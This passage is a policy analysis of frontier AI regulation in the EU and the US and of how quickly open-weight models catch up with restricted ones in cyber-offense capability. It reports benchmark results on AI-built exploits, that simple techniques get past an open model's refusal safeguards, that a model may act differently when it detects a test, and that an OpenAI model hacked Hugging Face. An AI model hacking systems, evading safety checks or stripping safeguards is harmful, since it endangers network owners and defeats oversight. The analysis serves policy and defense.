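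An old model that no outsider has reviewed can serve as the reference, much as an unreviewed cigarette from 2007 can serve as a predicate under American tobacco law. The code has better protections, though, including a third condition that cigarettes would fail. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the full assessment. A model that qualified only by comparison has not had a full assessment, so it probably cannot become the reference for the next one, which should limit baseline creep.

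A signatory cannot use this clause to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous rival, because it rarely knows enough about a rival's closed model and the reference model's own risks must be acceptable. But the code exempts a signatory from protecting a model's weights against theft if at least one downloadable model is more capable, much as the AI Diffusion Rule does. As open-weight models improve, this exemption will cover more closed models.

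The Act's definition of systemic risk is more vulnerable to baseline creep, because it depends on whether a model matches the most advanced models of the day. A developer that trains a model in late 2026 to the standard of 2024 can argue that the model falls outside the definition. That is harmless if the best models of 2024 were safe, but in a few years developers could make the same argument about models as capable as Mythos 5.

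### California's exclusion for public information

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains such a model must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law concerns *catastrophic risk*, the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or evading control.

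The definition includes a limited form of the futility argument. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) excludes a risk if it comes from information publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A *foundation model* is a general-purpose AI model of any size trained on broad data. A developer can therefore leave an explanation of how to make a toxin out of its risk assessment if a textbook contains it, but not if the only other source is an old chatbot, even one that anyone can download for free.

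The exclusion therefore sets the baseline at what people could find out without AI. Suppose a model released in 2026 explains a weapon-making step that no book or website covers, and models released in 2027 and 2028 do too. If older models counted as sources, only the first release would count as adding risk, and every later developer could ignore the problem. Under California's wording, the developers of all three models have to consider it. Anthropic's complaint in June 2026 that the capability was "widely available from other models" would not have met this test.

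Legislators may not have written the exclusion with baseline creep in mind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists it among changes that answered opponents' concerns. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have excluded only the largest AI models as sources, so information from a smaller, older chatbot could have counted as publicly available.

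The exclusion leaves unclear whether a website counts as a source other than a foundation model when someone posts a chatbot's answer there. It also covers only information, so a developer cannot use it to dismiss the risk that its model will attack a computer network on its own, even if many other models could do the same.

A developer might still cite the word "materially" to argue that rivals' models are relevant, since its own model contributes nothing material if an equally capable one is free. The argument looks weak because it resembles the asbestos mine owners' defense, which some courts would reject.

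California's law mainly requires disclosure, so the exclusion has less effect than it would in a law banning dangerous models. The law also requires each developer to follow its own published framework, and that framework may allow weaker safeguards when rivals' safeguards are weaker.

A developer must issue a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, but it must report critical safety incidents involving any of its frontier models, including older ones. The law encourages incident reports for models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations but does not require them. Legislators considered covering some smaller models but dropped them to reduce opposition. They conceded in the law's opening findings that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation.

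### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's law and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an identical definition of catastrophic risk. As in California, it is therefore no defense that an older AI model already has the capability. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

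New York does more about older models. Under the bill text from the New York State Senate, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The word "operate" covers a closed model released years earlier that is still running. But the statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, so it gives the state a register of developers without showing whether their old models are safe.

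Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53. Yearly audits could be useful for older models, because people often discover how to misuse a model after its release.

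### The federal review and open-weight models

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a classified test for deciding which models are "covered frontier models" and a voluntary arrangement for the government and selected partners to examine those models for up to 30 days before release. Gao (2026), writing in Chinese for the business outlet Yicai, reports that the threshold is secret and depends on a model's cyber capabilities. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing, but an analyst quoted in the article doubted that a company could refuse if the White House saw a national security risk.

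Officials showed the White House's AI vetting framework to AI companies on August 4. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the next day that the framework would leave out open models. That may change, as *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) cited sources who said officials were considering whether to include them.

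The administration did not publicly explain the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that a safety review would be fairly ineffective when anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards. According to the article, the bigger motive was probably to encourage American companies to compete with China's cheap open-weight models.

The argument that review would be ineffective applies to a review of safeguards, but not to a review of what a model can do without them. Open-weight models need this second kind of review before release more than closed models do, because nobody can recall them if officials later discover a danger. The argument about China is stronger, since a voluntary American review would probably not stop Chinese developers from publishing their models.

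The review takes place before release, so it does not cover models already on the market. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in September. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer could avoid review by showing that older models have the same abilities. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the test, but not to hide how the program works. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on the left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

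### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
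- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties.

Schiff's proposal is the closest to Huber's screening. Approval before release is the only kind of control that works fully on open weights, but by itself it does not cover older models. Liability could cover them, because a court could apply it to what an old model does after the law takes effect.

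Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, too late for any open-weight model released in the meantime.

### How compute thresholds drift

The EU, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models to regulate. Rijo gives the main reason, which is that compute is easy to count and hard to fake. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, so it can tell in advance whether a law will apply, whereas a capability test can only be run on a trained model.

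The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training. Three open-weight models show how quickly this can happen:

| Model | Released | Training operations | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 59% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Below about 8 × 10²⁴ | 80% |

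GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. The scores come from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (2025). DeepSeek's training figure uses the same formula as Llama's but counts only the 37 billion weights active at a time. The figure for gpt-oss assumes OpenAI's chips ran at their full 16-bit speed for all 2.1 million chip-hours of training, so the real number is probably lower.

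Llama 3.1 is above the EU's training-compute threshold, while the newer DeepSeek and gpt-oss models are below it even though they scored higher. DeepSeek needed less than a tenth of Llama's training compute. The comparison is limited because it uses one test and leaves out any compute spent generating training data. gpt-oss also reasons at length before it answers, and a training threshold does not count the extra compute this takes each time someone uses the model.

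*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that continued,

compute needed after *t* months = compute needed today × 2^(−*t*/8)

A capability that once took 10²⁶ operations (California's threshold) would take about 10²⁵ (the EU's threshold) 27 months later.

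Companies are also training larger models, so more models cross any fixed threshold. A regulator has to keep raising the threshold to cover only the frontier, but would have to lower it to keep covering the same danger. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, so that the law applies to models "at the frontier". This will probably push the threshold up, as happened with the limits on computer exports.

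Capability tests avoid this drift if the standard is fixed, such as whether a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. A regulator can also repeat a test on an old model when people find new ways to use it, whereas the model's training compute never changes. But testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Nobody knows how to eliminate these problems, but the EU's code requires signatories to minimize both.

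A test that only compares models with one another does not protect against baseline creep. For example, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Under that definition, a new model that only matches a dangerous model widely deployed two years earlier is not a frontier model.

The EU uses compute to decide which developers must report their models, then uses evidence about capability to add or remove models from the regulated group. This seems better than using either method alone. It could still miss a small but dangerous model, because the Commission has to notice the model or hear about it from its scientific panel. The standard for adding such a model is also relative, since it must match the most advanced models. Neither the EU nor California nor New York has written a fixed capability limit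 into law, and they mostly leave developers to define their own.

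## Open-weight models that catch up with restricted ones

Restricting a closed AI model keeps its abilities scarce only until someone publishes an open-weight model that can do the same things. The *open-closed lag* is the time between the two. In 2026 the lag was easiest to observe in finding and exploiting software flaws. In April, Anthropic restricted its best model for this task, and by the end of August anyone could download a model that came close to it in some tests.

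### Anthropic's head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it commercially (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company described it as the first model that could build a sophisticated *exploit*, a working attack on a software flaw, from start to finish by itself. Only members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defenders, could use it.

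Anthropic expected other developers to catch up. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the company wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models, and members found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The futility argument is weaker against a restriction like this, because Anthropic meant it to be temporary.

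### The July 2026 measurements

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models to measure how far open-weight models lag in cyber capability (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

AISI first gave the models 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill. The easiest needed only some technical background, and the hardest eight would normally need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

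The institute also tested the models on simulated computer networks. One test was a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at this kind of task.

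AISI concluded that the lag was now 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and AISI put less weight on the network results because it had only a few simulations.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A cheap model can make up for being unreliable by trying again. If one attempt in ten succeeds, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Retrying works better on AISI's simulated networks, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, than against a real company, where a failed attack may alert the people guarding the network.

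CAISI, the US government's testing body, reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and the model's overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

GLM-5.2 was still far behind Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Older models had matched Fable 5 on the flaws in the Amazon report, but those flaws were easy, and the restricted model was ahead on harder work.

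### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, with the weights due by July 27. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together before that date. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on 20 on average.

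K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in late August, was much closer to Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports results from two tests. In the first, Anthropic gave both models 410 attempts at ExploitBench and counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 built 50 and Mythos Preview built 56, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second, which had 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every task.

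Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if people think GLM-5.3 is dangerous. But others also found a large improvement. CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). GLM-5.2 had completed none in a similar suite, usually making early progress but not sustaining it (Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)).

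### Why estimates of the lag differ

In October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That sounds like a step back from AISI's figure, but the estimates measure different things:

| Who measured | Open-weight models | Abilities | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
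| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best models from January to May 2026 | Overall | 4 on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

Open-weight models tend to look better on short tasks than on long ones, because a long attack fails if the model gets stuck at any step. Estimates of how far they lag restricted models therefore depend on the mix of short and long tasks, and also on the scoring. On ExploitBench, CAISI gives credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counts only finished exploits. GLM-5.2's score on the same test also differed between CAISI's own report and the joint report.

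Another cause is that closed models improve in jumps. No model beat the best closed models of February 2026 on these tests until Mythos Preview arrived in April. A tester who judges GLM-5.3 equal to Mythos Preview will put the lag at less than five months, but one who judges it slightly weaker will match it to a February model and put the lag at more than six. A small difference in score can therefore change the estimate by two months. Counting back from August by Epoch's figure gives January or February, so GLM-5.3 had apparently not yet caught up with Mythos Preview on Epoch's index.

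Open-weight models in 2026 were probably about four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average overall lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so by that measure it had not shrunk.

### What a few months are worth

AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get something similar without the safeguards. Such a delay is worth something only if defenders use it. Suppose that once defenders know about a flaw, owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* months. Then after *t* months,

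share still vulnerable = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

| How fast owners patch | Vulnerable after 5 months | Vulnerable after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half every 2 months | 18% | 9% |
| Half every 12 months | 75% | 67% |

A five-month head start gives owners who patch quickly a lot of protection, and two more months halve their remaining exposure. Owners who patch slowly are mostly exposed even after seven months. These figures are invented, but they show why the difference between five months and seven may matter less than how fast hospitals and small businesses install updates.

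The head start can also end early for a particular flaw. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw before many users have received the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. The model produced a working attack on all six versions they tried, for about $1,000 of computing each. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, has since fixed another flaw that the attacks on the latest versions needed. The researchers spent around $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, which failed, but they warned that better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

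So finding 10,000 flaws helps only if the fixes reach users quickly, and publishing a fix slowly may even help attackers.

### Patching and attacks in autumn 2026

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

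Software makers fixed far more flaws than before. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in early November that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, but Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in the coming months (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

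Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency blamed widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It also said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. AI had let attackers work faster, more persistently and at lower cost, but had not given them abilities that a typical attacker lacked.

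The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly exploiting old flaws rather than ones that companies had just discovered. Chmura had predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase. Project Glasswing was good at finding unknown flaws, but it could not make a neglected company install updates that were already available.

The evidence does not show that GLM-5.3 caused the rise, although the rise began soon after Z.ai published the model. Some attackers used resold access instead, and hacking software had also improved. If open-weight models had not existed, some of the attackers who used them would presumably have bought resold access, so *q* in the formula 1 − *qe* would have been above zero. However, a company that finds a reseller can cut off its access, which is not possible with a downloaded model.

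On December 1 the NCSC issued a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulation, in which nobody had planted a flaw (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*). If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, people will be able to download a comparable model between April and July 2027.

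### The dispute over an open-weight Mythos

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, has been among the most persistent critics of the alarm over open weights. In April, he argued there that the reaction to Mythos Preview turned many unknowns into one broad policy against open models, which could leave defenders less prepared. After GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month, he went further and wrote that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". In his view, there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a step change.

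The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". Lambert treated claims like this as predictions that GLM-5.3 could now test, and thought they were failing.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws in October, which some people called "Black October", and emergency teams under strain. By the end of that month, Lambert still largely defended the earlier argument but was nervous about it, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive and disruptive change in how companies maintain software. Lambert kept the earlier essay's point that finding a flaw is only one of the steps an attacker must complete to do harm.

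"Acceleration" is a good description of what the NCSC reported in November. In December the agency used "step change" to describe what models could do in tests, and a step change in harm may or may not follow. The people who expected a disaster within weeks of an open release were wrong, at least about GLM-5.3.

The release of GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for 143 days and had found thousands of flaws. If the autumn was milder than some people feared, this head start may be one of the reasons, but nobody can tell how much it contributed.

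Joshua Saxe makes nearly the opposite argument to Lambert's in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Saxe points out that criminals can run an open-weight model privately, where no company watches what they ask, and use it at many stages of an attack. On this view, a weaker model can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one whose developer might notice and ban the account, which would put *e* above 1. This is persuasive for criminals who need help over weeks or months, but less so for an attack that depends on one very difficult exploit that only the strongest models can build.

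### Z.ai's delay and the case for limits before release

On August 14, Z.ai announced that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register to use their most capable models for security work and have set no end date for that requirement.

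Z.ai used the delay to train the model to refuse malicious tasks and to add systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Baptista and Chen report that critics doubted these safeguards would survive once people could alter the model. The critics were largely right. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and Vonk estimates that removing them costs about $1,200. The two-week delay also lengthened the head start by only about a tenth, because 129 days had already passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

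The delay still set a useful precedent because a Chinese developer accepted that some weights are too dangerous to publish immediately. It also let partners report problems while Z.ai could still fix them.

Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have strong defensive tools, and that a few companies should not control those tools. The argument has some merit, since Project Glasswing had about 200 member firms, while thousands of volunteers maintain software that those firms depend on. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. It is unclear whether the volunteers need the weights themselves or whether supervised access to a closed model would serve them nearly as well.

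The argument for limits before release is that nobody can recall open weights, while a developer who waits loses only some time if the danger turns out to be small. This favors testing before release and waiting when the results are bad. How long to wait remains an open question, and the benefits of openness are lost in the meantime.

Anthropic mainly criticizes GLM-5.3 for its weak safeguards. In practice, that comes close to objecting to the release itself, since users can get around any open-weight model's safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned in August about open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier.

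Both companies would gain if customers had fewer free alternatives, just as Z.ai gains from presenting openness as fairness. Artzi complained in July that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow (*Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, 2026). The debate had become heated that month because an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, and because open models seemed to be catching up with restricted ones.

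That summer people were also debating whether to ban open-weight models, and a podcast by Lambert discussed the cybersecurity case against bans. The best open-weight models are Chinese, which limits what an American ban could do. It could stop American companies from using or hosting GLM-5.3, but it could not stop Z.ai from publishing the next version or a criminal in another country from downloading it. For foreign attackers *q* would be close to 1, while American defenders who obeyed the law would lose a cheap tool. A ban makes more sense as a response to other worries, such as dependence on Chinese suppliers. Limits on release need the cooperation of the developer's country. The US government's review framework left out even American open models when officials presented it in August.

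### What governments and companies can do after release

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each. That would fill four 80-gigabyte chips, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on one. Most people who want to use a model this large will therefore rent access from a hosting company, which can check who its customers are and watch for attacks, much as the developer of a closed model does. At present this protection seems weak. Ament and colleagues used several hosting companies, including Z.ai itself, and none of them blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but an attacker could make the same claim.

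Hosting limits would probably stop careless or inexperienced attackers and few others. A well-funded group can buy the chips or rent them from a company that doesn't vet its customers.

Faster patching works against every attacker, whichever model they use. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but Ament and colleagues built their attacks in less than two days. They advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship and to shorten the time between testing a fix and releasing it. In December, the NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours. Large technology companies can probably do this, but for a hospital with equipment it cannot switch off, disconnecting old systems may be more realistic.

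**Controls on later steps.** An attacker who has broken into a network usually still has to find something valuable, get it out and turn it into money. Saxe describes a criminal economy of people who sell access to hacked networks, marketplaces for hacking tools, and services that move the payments. Police can shut down marketplaces and freeze payments even when no one can restrict the attacker's model, and AI companies can cut off the illegal resellers that the NCSC mentioned. These measures do less against foreign governments, which may want secrets or disruption instead of money.
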